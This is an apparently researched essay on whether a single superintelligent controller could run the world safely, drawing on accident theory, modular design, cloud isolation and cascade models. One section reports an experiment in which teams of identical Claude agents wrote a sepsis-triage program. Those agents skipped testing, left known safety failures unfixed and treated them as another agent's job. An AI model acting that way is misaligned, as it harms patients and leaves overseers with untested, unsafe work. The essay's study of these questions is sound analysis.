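Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both theories go wrong. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that most of the systems the Berkeley group studied were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few connections between them and left enough room between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its jets, and its crews use slowly changing technology that they understand almost completely.

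Even the junior sailor's power to stop a landing depends on these conditions, because a jet that breaks off its approach over open sea is nearly always safe. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots could not have known about the other aircraft, so preventing these near misses would require different procedures or a different airport layout.

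Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated each industry as if it had a single design. Engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a plant, though the simpler choice is often less efficient. Perrow argued mainly against backups and add-on safety devices, which are among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead use a less dangerous material, or fit an interlock that physically prevents two actions from happening together. Such changes may make the system simpler.

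They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that his reasoning may be circular. He may have placed some systems on his chart partly by how often he thought they had accidents. If so, a safe system would always be classified as loosely coupled or linear and could never count against the theory.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system keeps within constraints. For example, aircraft stay a minimum distance apart, and the power is off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint. To enforce one, a controller needs an accurate model of the process, feedback to keep the model accurate, and some means of acting.

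The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its controller had a false model of the lander's state. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief signal, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Every component had done what its designers specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the crash.

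The optimists' best answer to the objection that there are too many combinations of failures to check is that a controller may not have to check them all. If it keeps aircraft five miles apart, they will not collide, whether the trouble began with a radio fault, a storm or a tired pilot. Enforcing one constraint can prevent accidents from causes that nobody listed, provided the controller can tell when the system is approaching the limit and can still act.

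At Three Mile Island the obvious constraint was to keep the core under water, but the operators had no instrument that measured the water level around it. Some constraints also become obvious only after an accident, such as that the lander's software should have ignored any signal from the legs until the ground was near. Leveson's approach therefore narrows Perrow's problem without removing it, since someone still has to choose the right constraints and find a way to measure whether they are being met.

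The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows that enforcement can prevent accidents when the constraint is clear. Its only aims are to keep submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. In 45 years, no submarine in the programme had been lost through hull failure, though there had been losses of other kinds. Leveson and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because flooding is always a disaster for the mission, so the Navy rarely has to weigh preventing it against other goals. A controller in charge of everything would constantly face conflicts between constraints, as hospitals do when treating a patient and not treating them both carry risks.

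### Why complexity depends on the operator

The main argument for a superhuman controller starts from Perrow's own definition of a normal accident. He wrote that the interactions in one are usually "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", but whether an interaction is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. Leveson and colleagues note that, under Perrow's definitions, a system accident differs from a component failure accident only in that nobody could anticipate it. The same plant could therefore be complex for one operator and almost linear for another.

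The accident at Three Mile Island supports the view that a capable enough controller could prevent such accidents. The rising water level misled the operators, but Michelson, an engineer, understood how this could happen and had described such an accident in a memo beforehand. The crew at Davis-Besse had also faced a stuck valve and worked it out in time. An operator who had read every report in the industry, and could compare them with a hundred alarms in a few seconds, would probably have closed the backup valve long before 6:22.

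On this view, a more capable controller would turn more of Perrow's complex interactions into ordinary ones without needing to alter the plant. Experience has done something similar for human operators. Perrow thought that many production processes began as complex and tightly coupled and became less so as people learned how they worked.

He also quotes an engineer who drew the opposite lesson from the idea of a superhuman operator. The engineer's chemical plant had overheated during a start-up. Operators were supposed to lower the pressure of the fuel gas and judge the effect from the temperature of the chemicals leaving the furnace. But at some pressures there was more fuel than the air could burn. The excess passed into another part of the furnace without affecting that temperature, so the operators could easily misjudge what was happening. Some louvers had also stuck. The engineer wrote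 that if a plant was so complex that only "superhuman operators" could keep it within safe limits, "then it needs some modification".

Perrow thought the idea of superhuman operators was absurd and that the sensible course was to change the plant. If such operators existed, the owners could leave the plant alone, and it might well be safe. They could also build a more complicated plant that only a superhuman operator could run. Perrow describes a similar effect on ski slopes, where better equipment and smoother runs attracted more novices, so the number of accidents did not necessarily fall. A controller that kept adding complexity until it reached the limit of its own understanding would face as many surprises as people do now, and the people around it would understand almost nothing of what it was running. It could choose to stop well short of that limit, but intelligence alone would not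 make it do so.

The furnace also shows where a better operator would still have trouble. Perrow thought there was little anyone could reasonably do to monitor the louvers. If two states of a plant produce identical readings, an operator can't tell them apart by reasoning about the readings, although a clever one might find a safe test that does. Some of the engineer's knowledge also came from the accident itself. A superhuman operator might have worked out the problem with the unburned fuel from chemistry and a plan of the furnace, but it could not have deduced that a particular louver was stuck.

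Perrow's theory also concerns tight coupling, not just complexity. Once oil is burning in a tanker's engine room, the crew may understand the fire perfectly and still be unable to put it out. Acting faster would help with some disturbances, but others are physically impossible to stop by the time anyone can detect them.

### The authority dilemma

Even a brilliant operator has to work within an organisation, and so faces Perrow's dilemma about central control and local discretion. People would have to follow orders from above without question, but also be free to ignore the manual when they could see that it did not fit. Perrow and his colleagues saw why both were necessary, but "could not find a way to have both".

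The early American space programme had the same conflict. Engineers wanted to automate as much of the spacecraft as possible and control the rest from the ground. Perrow found that each mysterious fault in flight intensified the argument over how much to leave to the astronauts.

Giving local operators freedom can also cause accidents. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, in clear weather, on a flight that had been announced in advance. The political scientist Scott Snook, whose study Perrow discusses, found no major failure behind it. Over three years of safe daily flights, the fighter pilots, the helicopter crews and the crews of the radar planes had each made small, practical changes to the written procedures. Each change worked well locally, but together they left the groups poorly coordinated.

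The Berkeley group thought carriers had found a way around the dilemma. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations its people work almost as equals, and a senior officer gives a direct order only when they cannot agree. Leveson's objection applies here too, because the only kind of decision the most junior sailors can make alone is to stop, and in a hospital or on a power grid stopping may be more dangerous than continuing.

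A superintelligent controller might escape the dilemma by placing a copy of itself at every power station, port and factory. The copies would share its goals and skills, so each would do what the controller would have done with the same information, without being drilled in obedience. This would remove much of the distrust and rivalry that make it hard for human organisations to leave decisions to people on the spot.

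However, each copy would know more about its own site than about the others, so two copies could take steps that were sensible separately but disastrous together. If the copies shared all their information, they would amount to one very large central controller. It would have to process the details of every site at once, which is the burden that local decisions are meant to relieve.

### An experiment with teams of identical agents

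*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this arrangement by comparing a single AI agent with a team of nine, all running the same model. One agent in the team managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. Each agent had its own record of the task and could learn what the others knew only through messages and shared files.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers ran each arrangement about thirty times with each of five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic.

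The teams made more dangerous choices than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore did not reliably make a team safer or more dangerous.

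The researchers used another AI model to read the agents' transcripts. Agents in a team were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. Those that did discover the problem were less likely to fix it, and sometimes treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, the single agent had an estimated advantage of 24 points on the sepsis task, which fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempts at repair. The same behaviour appeared in the news task, but explained less of the gap there.

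Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and usually study it in crowds of strangers. These agents, by contrast, had the same training and no competing interests. Their values had been good enough to produce safer programs when one of them worked alone, but dividing the work was enough to change the result.

Some of the remedies resemble practices the Berkeley group admired, and these did poorly. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, which is close to the rule on a carrier's deck, did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The best remedy was more centralised. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of overall safety, with permission to change any part of the program.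 With both measures, the teams chose about as safely as a single agent on the sepsis task.

It is hard to say how far this result applies to a superintelligent controller. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a later system might be trained specifically to work as a group. The safety lead in their experiment could read all of a small program and had time to rewrite it. A safety lead for the world's power grids would need to understand all of them, often within seconds, and would face Perrow's dilemma again. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that copies would coordinate well simply because they are identical.

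### Getting local knowledge to the centre

The dilemma would be much less serious if the centre could know whatever the people on the spot know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that this was impossible for an economy, because much of the relevant knowledge is local, changes quickly, and is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the two obstacles to central planning by turning unspoken skill into data that a company can copy and send elsewhere, and by letting a central office process far more data at once.

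They support this with a mathematical model of a headquarters and a number of local managers. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, the model favours leaving them in control. If it can, central control is certain to produce more value when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of managers and K is the number of their operations that headquarters can process. The gain from coordination is λ, so a value of 2 means that effort is worth twice as much when headquarters coordinates the operations. The share of their own effort's value that managers can realise without headquarters is α.

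If ten managers can each realise half the value alone, and headquarters can process only two of the operations, coordination has to make effort about 8.1 times as valuable before central control is sure to be better. The figure falls to 3.2 if headquarters can process five operations, and to 1.6 if it can process all ten. As AI lets headquarters process more operations, central control becomes worthwhile in more cases.

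Businesses were moving in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and the managers' job was to carry them out.

The model measures economic value and has no term for accidents, so it cannot show that central control would be safe. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions, several of which matter most in an emergency. Signals take time to travel, AI systems that learn from past data handle common cases better than rare ones, and no plan can cover every contingency, including the new ones the machines create. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these forces to weaken as AI improves, though they think local decisions may keep an advantage in periods of turbulence.

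Aircraft carriers show how much knowledge a central controller would have to acquire. In the 1980s the Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson. To work as intended, it needed almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated, which Rochlin and colleagues judged nearly impossible to supply without a large special effort. Most of that knowledge had never been written down, and it changed with each new type of aircraft. A modern AI system could learn much of it by watching the crew. If the controller ran the ship with its own machines, it would have less to learn from people, because the machines could record what they did from the start. But a record of how the ship normally works would not contain a combination of faults that had never happened before. The first sign of such a combination might be a strange noise in one compartment, which the controller could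 detect only if that compartment had a microphone.

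## The case that one controller could keep the world loosely coupled

A controller would have much less to foresee if the parts of the world could not easily affect one another, because an unexpected event in one part would then matter only there. Supporters of this view point out that a single decision-maker does not need tight links between the things it controls. For example, someone who owns bakeries in two towns can set the prices in both, but if each has its own oven and flour, a fire in one does not stop the other from baking.

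Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, an article that applies Perrow's ideas to AI, says AI could either tighten or loosen the links in an organisation. It argues that loosening them means making sure every part can operate autonomously. For a world under one controller, a practical test would be whether each region could keep running for some weeks after losing contact with the centre.

### The two watchmakers

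The best-known argument for modules, or groups of parts that hold together on their own, is a parable by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit, and if he puts an unfinished one down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and then joins ten larger groups into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies, but if he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

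Suppose each man has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he completes 1,000 steps in a row, and his chance of that on any one attempt is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten steps in a row, which he manages 90 percent of the time.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. He reasoned that Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against 5) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly, but Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to finish. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which he rounded up. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) still repeats his figure.

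The exact answer is about half that. If the chance of an interruption at each step is p, the average number of steps needed to get through n in a row is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

Tempus needs 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so he is about 2,000 times faster. Simon's shortcut counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and use all ten parts.

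The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus's time compared with Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 2,000 times as long |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times as long |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 5% shorter |

Tempus is faster when the chance of a call during any one step is below about 1 in 4,800, because Hora has 110 extra steps even when no one calls. In *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois suggests that if calls are very rare, Tempus might also make the more accurate watch, since he can tune all its parts to one another.

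Simon used the parable to explain how complex forms of life could have evolved in the time available, and he warned against taking his numbers seriously. The parable is about building things rather than accidents, but its lesson that a disturbance destroys only the group it hits applies to both, provided the finished groups are stable. A region that would starve without weekly deliveries from its neighbours is not stable in this sense, even if it has its own name and borders.

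### Links between modules

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. Such a system has a more manageable number of dangerous combinations. A hundred plants that can all affect one another have 161,700 possible sets of three, but if they form ten separate groups of ten, only 1,200 of those sets lie within a single group. Loosening the links therefore reduces complexity as well as coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) likewise argues that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity.

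Simon used "hierarchy" for systems made of modules within modules, even when no module gives orders to another. He identified the modules by who interacts with whom. People in a village, for example, talk mostly to their own families, whether or not the village has a chief. An organisation's chain of command can therefore differ from its pattern of interactions, as it would have to in a loosely coupled singleton.

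He also noted that telephone wires, like nerve cells, allow strong interactions over long distances. Two regions on different continents might therefore belong to the same module if a cable lets the power stations in each respond instantly to those in the other.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's article, considered near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Some connections cut across the modules, and because they are nonlinear, a small change can have a large effect that is hard to predict. The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which exploded on the Mississippi, had its cargo and engines in separate compartments, but the oil still got through.

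Separating the modules completely would be safer, but then they could not trade or help one another. Langlois describes a compromise in which they communicate only through a common interface, a fixed set of rules for what may pass between them. Everything else about a module stays hidden from the others.

IBM learned in the 1960s why hiding information can help. Fred Brooks, who managed the team writing the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, wanted every programmer to see the details of every part. Within six months the project's workbook was five feet thick, with about 150 pages of changes a day. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers should instead know as little as possible about parts other than their own.

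Hiding information from modules would be useful even to a superintelligent controller that could read documentation of any length and had no need to save effort, because a module cannot come to depend on information it has no access to. If a port's machinery is given only the information that 500 containers will arrive by Friday, an engineer can rebuild the railway that brings them without disrupting the port.

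Modules also have drawbacks. Langlois recounts that in the 1990s car manufacturers tried to buy large ready-made sections from suppliers and bolt them together. They gave this up because the parts of a car depend on one another much more than the parts of a computer do. Tight coupling can also improve quality. In a just-in-time factory, one bad part may stop the whole line, so everyone has a strong reason to find and fix defects that a warehouse of spares would hide.

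### Perrow's remedies

In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) argued that some dangerous systems could be changed. He recommended breaking them into units joined by monitored links, though he accepted that this would make them less efficient. He preferred a clumsy design that tolerates faults to an elegant one that is sensitive to them, and he wanted safety measures built in from the start.

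In his later retrospective essay, Perrow gave two more advantages of modules. People can try inventive designs inside one module, and they can test modules separately instead of testing the whole system. Separate testing would partly answer Downer's worry about untested assumptions. A controller could run a new kind of power grid in one region for several years before building it elsewhere, although it would learn little about how the regions affect one another.

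Perrow's main historical example is the contrast between New England's giant nineteenth-century textile mills and the small firms around Philadelphia. Each New England mill made cheap cloth from start to finish, with technology that hardly changed, and the owners also controlled the towns and the water that drove the machines. The Philadelphia industry was just as large in total, but its family firms made better and more expensive fabrics. Some only rented a room with a power supply. People switched between being owners and workers, and new techniques spread quickly as they moved between firms.

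Perrow traces the difference partly to law. Massachusetts made it easy to accumulate capital, so rich Bostonians could build huge mills, while Pennsylvania encouraged investment in public services such as transport. Weaving cloth required neither arrangement. This is encouraging here because it suggests that whoever sets the rules can choose how concentrated an industry becomes.

In *Organizing America*, a review in The Wilson Quarterly of Perrow's book on the subject, the journalist Robert Samuelson objects that the two regions served different markets. New England, he argues, supplied the cheap goods that a mass market needed, while Philadelphia sold to smaller and choosier markets. If he is right, a world of small modules might be safer but poorer.

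Having many small, separate mills limits the damage from a fire, but it does not help much when the price of cloth falls for all of them. Both regions began a slow decline at the end of the century, when they faced foreign competition and cheaper labour in the American South.

Perrow came close to proposing central authority over a loosely coupled economy. According to *Risky business*, a 2007 review in Issues in Science and Technology of his book *The Next Catastrophe*, he wanted a stronger government and more centralised regulation, but more fragmented and dispersed operations in critical industries. He thought this was politically unrealistic and settled for shrinking the targets, so that any one disaster would do less harm. A controller with authority over the whole world would not face the same political obstacles.

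However, Perrow's 1999 article gives the greatest weight to independent outside groups, which a singleton would lack. He wanted them to have a larger part in investigating accidents and changing organisations, so that a dense network of them would act as a check on a risky system. A controller could appoint sceptics, reward reports of errors and publish its records, all of which he also recommended. It could even invite people to investigate it, but they would have no power over it except what it chose to give them.

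### Beer's viable system model

Perrow's remedies leave open how much freedom each unit should have. The British management theorist Stafford Beer tried to answer this with the viable system model, a general design for organisations that he developed over thirty years. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he defines a viable system as one that can exist independently, and argues that all such systems need the same five functions.

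In a world under one controller, the functions might work as follows:

1. Regions run their own power, food and transport.
2. A coordinating function stops them from getting in one another's way, for instance by all buying the same grain at once.
3. An operational centre shares out resources and watches over the regions as a group.
4. A planning function looks outward and ahead.
5. A policy function decides what the whole system is for.

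Each region, and each city within it, is a viable system with all five functions. The VSM Test's *Viable System Model* also lists an audit function and a separate channel for alarm signals.

Beer based the design on a law from the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who used "variety" to mean the number of different states that something can be in. Under this law, a controller can at best divide the number of different outcomes by the number of responses it has. If a factory faces twelve kinds of disturbance and its head office has three possible responses, at least four different outcomes remain, and some of them may be bad. Managers must therefore reduce the variety that reaches them or increase the variety of their own responses. Giving units autonomy reduces the variety that reaches managers, because a unit that deals with its own problems does not have to pass them up.

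Beer stresses that autonomy does not mean zero interference. A unit always gives up some freedom when it joins a larger system, and he ridicules companies' promises to leave new subsidiaries alone.

He also describes senior managers who interfere too much. Most have come up through operations, and when something goes wrong there, they "dive down" into a problem they understand and never come back up. The organisation can then react to events, but it can no longer plan. A superintelligent controller might manage both the details and the planning. But regions that never had to solve a problem themselves might be unable to do so after losing contact with the centre.

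Beer's case for autonomy rests on the limits of human managers. A controller with a far wider range of responses than theirs would need to delegate less, so it would have to leave regions autonomous for safety, even when it could run them better itself.

The largest use of the model was in Chile between 1971 and 1973, under President Salvador Allende. In the Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan*, a Chilean participant recalls that Beer spent two years advising on how to organise the public sector of the economy. The coup of 1973 ended the work, so the project is poor evidence of whether such a design can prevent accidents. Beer had assumed that the policy function was Allende, but Allende told him it was the people. In a singleton, too, people could decide the world's purpose while a machine handled the other four functions.

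### Shuffle sharding

Engineers can isolate the customers of one large system from each other without giving each customer separate equipment. Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, uses a method called shuffle sharding in Route 53, its service for looking up the internet addresses of websites. Attackers often flood such services with fake requests to take a website offline.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with an example of eight servers. If every server can handle every customer, one customer with a faulty or hostile stream of requests can bring down all eight, because each time a server fails, another takes over its work and fails too.

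If the servers are divided into four fixed pairs, the faulty customer can bring down only its own pair, so a quarter of the customers lose service.

In shuffle sharding, each customer gets any two of the eight servers, and different customers' pairs can overlap. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If customers are spread evenly over them, and a faulty one brings down both of its servers, then:

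- 1 pair in 28 (4 percent of customers) loses both servers;
- 12 pairs in 28 (43 percent) lose one server and still have the other;
- 15 pairs in 28 (54 percent) lose nothing.

The 43 percent are safe only if their software tries the second server when the first does not answer, and if that server has room for them. With equal customers, the six remaining servers each carry about 29 percent more work than before. Shuffle sharding therefore still depends on slack, but it uses that slack better than fixed pairs do. When only one server breaks down, its partner in a fixed pair does twice as much work, while under shuffle sharding the other seven servers each do about 14 percent more.

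The number of possible server combinations grows quickly with the number of servers. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

The protection weakens when several customers cause trouble at once. Brooker (2026), an engineer's blog post on a related method, notes that the isolation is strong only if a relatively small share of customers misbehave. With eight servers, faulty customers on separate pairs would have these effects:

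| Servers down | Customers cut off, fixed pairs | Customers cut off, shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% |
| 6 | 75% | 54% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

A controller could apply the same idea to physical supplies, for example by letting each city draw on two of eight food depots, with the pair varying from city to city. But a city needs roads and lorries to reach its second depot, while a computer can try another server in a fraction of a second. The overlaps could also let a crop disease carried on the lorries spread from one depot to any other through shared cities, whereas fixed pairs would confine it to two depots.

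### What the modules would still share

AWS's earlier account, *Shuffle Sharding*, describes the technique as a way to isolate problems that come from requests, such as one that triggers a bug. If all eight servers run the same software and the software itself fails, it makes no difference how the customers are divided among them.

The main objection to a loosely coupled world under one controller is that the regions would still share that controller's beliefs, software and updates, even though they might have separate power stations and months of food. A single mistake could therefore harm every region, just as someone who owns bakeries in two towns can ruin the bread in both by sending them one bad recipe.

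Suppose the world is divided into ten regions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten regions fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an error in the controller disables every region. The chance of a worldwide failure is then about 1 in 1,000, and dividing the world into a hundred regions would not reduce it.

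Langlois's common interface has a similar weakness, since it is the one part that connects to every module. He also warns that a modular structure is hard to maintain, because people are always tempted to add convenient connections that undermine it. The controller could add such connections anywhere, and would have to keep resisting the temptation to do so.

The controller could instead make the regions differ from one another, as Maas recommended for AI systems. Intel did the reverse with its chip factories. It knew it could not fully understand how everything in a factory interacted, so it copied each successful one exactly, down to the colour of the bathroom walls. Copying preserves whatever made the first factory work, along with any hidden flaws. A controller that designed ten different regions would avoid some shared flaws but lose the benefit of a proven design, and a mistake in its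 own understanding could still affect all ten.

More independence would require separate systems in each region, trained differently and able to refuse updates. These systems might disagree with the centre and with one another, which would bring back some of the coordination problems a single controller is supposed to solve. If one agency had the final say, the arrangement would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but it would no longer be one mind running everything.

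Physical buffers offer some protection even against a shared error. If a faulty update closed every port in the world for a week, regions with three months of food would have time to recover, provided something could still detect the error and reverse it. Buffers would be less useful if the error led the controller to empty them.

A controller could also update one region at a time and wait to see what happened before updating the next. AWS recommends organising software releases to match the boundaries that contain other failures, so that a bad release does limited damage. Waiting would catch faults that appear within the waiting period, but not slower ones like the fault that tore open an Aloha Airlines fuselage when the aircraft was 19 years old.

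## How far a local failure spreads: models of cascades

A failure that begins in one region can also reach others through the links between them. Whether it does depends on the number of links, their strength and what they carry. Engineers, physicists and ecologists have modeled this mathematically in power grids, food webs and other networks. None of their models describes a world under one controller, but they help show which kinds of integration would make such a world dangerous.

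### Branching

The simplest model ignores the layout of the system and counts failures in stages. Each failure causes a random number of others in the next stage, and r is the average of that number. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, use this model for blackouts. If one part fails first, the expected number of failures is r in the next stage, r² in the one after, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected total is

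1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

This total grows slowly at first and then steeply. The last column below applies if the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events.

| Average further failures per failure (r) | Expected total from one failure | Chance that one failure leads to at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically zero |
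| 0.9 | 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.7% |
| 1 | limited only by the system's size | 2.5% |
| 1.2 | limited only by the system's size | 31% |

In a system of 1,000 parts, a cascade at r = 1 involves about 50 failures on average, but few cascades are close to that size. Half stop after one or two failures, and about one in forty brings down everything. Even at r = 1.2, more than two-thirds of single failures die out. A system could therefore survive most of its failures for some time after crossing the threshold, so a good record does not prove that r is below 1.

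Integration matters because r depends on both the number of links and the chance that each link passes on a failure. If a plant supplies ten others, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing when the plant does, r is 0.5. If it supplies twenty plants at the same risk, r rises to 1. If those twenty keep enough stock to halve their risk, r falls back to 0.5.

*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimated r from a North American utility's records of 8,864 power-line outages over ten years. The average was 0.29, so each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, including itself. But r rose as a cascade went on, from 0.18 in the first stage to roughly 0.75 from the fifth stage onwards, when each outage leads to a total of about four. This may be because every lost line puts more strain on the rest, or because the cascades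 that last this long are the ones that began in bad conditions. Dobson and Carreras found that the best way to prevent long cascades was to reduce r in the early stages, which suggests that a controller would gain more from a quick response than from a large one later.

*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) points out that the model leaves out the layout of the network, the flow of power and the operator's response. But an r measured from real outages does reflect the operators' work, because the records don't include the outages they prevented, so the same grid would have a lower r with a better operator.

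### May's stability condition

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May published a condition for the stability of a system with many interacting parts. Many ecologists then believed that intricacy made ecosystems stable, because if one species disappeared, the others would have more ways to adjust. May meant his work as something of a polemic against this view, according to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026).

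May assumed that each part would return to normal after a small disturbance if left alone. He then linked the parts at random, with each effect equally likely to be positive or negative. S is the number of parts, C is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link compared with a part's own tendency to recover. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

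σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

A system with 1,000 parts and a σ of 0.05 becomes unstable when more than 40 percent of the possible links exist. At 10 percent, the left side is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and the system is stable. At 50 percent, it is 0.05 × √500, or about 1.12, and the system is unstable. Here "unstable" means that a small disturbance grows and the system moves away from its present state. An unstable system does not necessarily collapse, since it may settle into another state that is no worse.

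SC is roughly the number of other parts that affect each part, so dividing a large system into modules makes it more stable in this model only if each part ends up with fewer or weaker links. May did describe an example with 12 species in which modules helped. Models with random links among all 12 were almost never stable, but 35 percent were stable when the same number of links lay inside three separate groups of four. His condition gives both arrangements the same value, so it does not reflect this advantage of very small groups.

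Later ecologists objected that links in nature are not random. More prey leads to more predators, for example, but more predators leads to fewer prey. Opposite effects like these tend to damp a disturbance, while two effects in the same direction amplify it. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review, gives a version of the condition that allows for this:

σ√(SC) × (1 + ρ) < 1.

Here ρ is the correlation between the effects that two linked parts have on each other. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, put it at about −0.64 for predators and prey, and +0.64 for a mixture of pairs that help each other and pairs that harm each other. If all pairs help each other, a different and much stricter condition applies. For 1,000 parts and a σ of 0.05, their results give these limits:

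| How two linked parts affect each other | Largest share of possible links at which the system is stable |
|---|---|
| In opposite directions | 100% |
| At random | 40% |
| Some pairs help each other, other pairs harm each other | 15% |
| All pairs help each other | 2.5% |

Allesina and Tang note that their conditions apply to any system of differential equations at equilibrium, not only to ecosystems. A warehouse's stock and its orders affect each other in opposite directions, because low stock leads to more orders and more orders raise the stock. Power stations and the communication networks that control them support each other, so a fall in one brings down the other. A world with many mutually supporting links could become unstable with far fewer links than May's condition suggests.

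But realistic structure does not always help. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey in patterns like those of real food webs, the webs became less stable. In one set of simulations, the largest web with at least an even chance of being stable shrank from 148 species to 75.

*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) uses a method from control theory that can test a particular system instead of a random one. In the simplest test, opposite effects of equal strength cancel out, however strong they are. The system is stable if the remaining imbalance is too small to overwhelm the part with the weakest tendency to recover. Thorne reads May's result as describing how systems without structure tend to lose stability as they grow. A controller that designed the links could avoid a random arrangement, but it would need to know the strength and direction of each effect.

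### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each has random internal links, and every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network.

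A cascade then goes back and forth:

1. Some nodes in network A fail, and their partners in network B fail with them.
2. Other nodes in A lose their connection to its main part, so they and their partners fail too.
3. These losses break up network B, where more nodes lose their connection and bring down their partners in A.
4. This continues until no more nodes fail or neither network has a main part left.

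A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a main part as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For the dependent pair, the threshold is about 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, the single network can therefore lose up to 75 percent of its nodes, but the pair can lose only about 39 percent.

The pair also collapses more suddenly. When the single network has lost 39 percent of its nodes, about 54 percent of the original number still work, and this share falls smoothly towards zero as the losses approach 75 percent. In the pair, about 31 percent still work just before the threshold and almost none just after it. Just before collapse, the pair would be damaged but still working, with little sign of how close it was to failing.

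Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with very many links, lose their usual advantage when two networks depend on each other. A single network with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes survives random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. In a dependent pair, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network, and if that node fails early, the hub fails too.

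These results assume complete dependence, meaning that no node has a battery or a second supplier, and no small group of nodes can keep working after it loses contact with the rest. A region that could run itself for several weeks would break this assumption. The model therefore shows the danger of a controller letting every region rely on every other, but it isn't an argument against a loosely coupled world under one controller.

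Physicists have reproduced the sudden collapse in coupled layers of superconducting material (*Multilayer network science*, 2025). The material could go tens or even hundreds of seconds with almost no visible change before it collapsed, according to measurements reported in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025).

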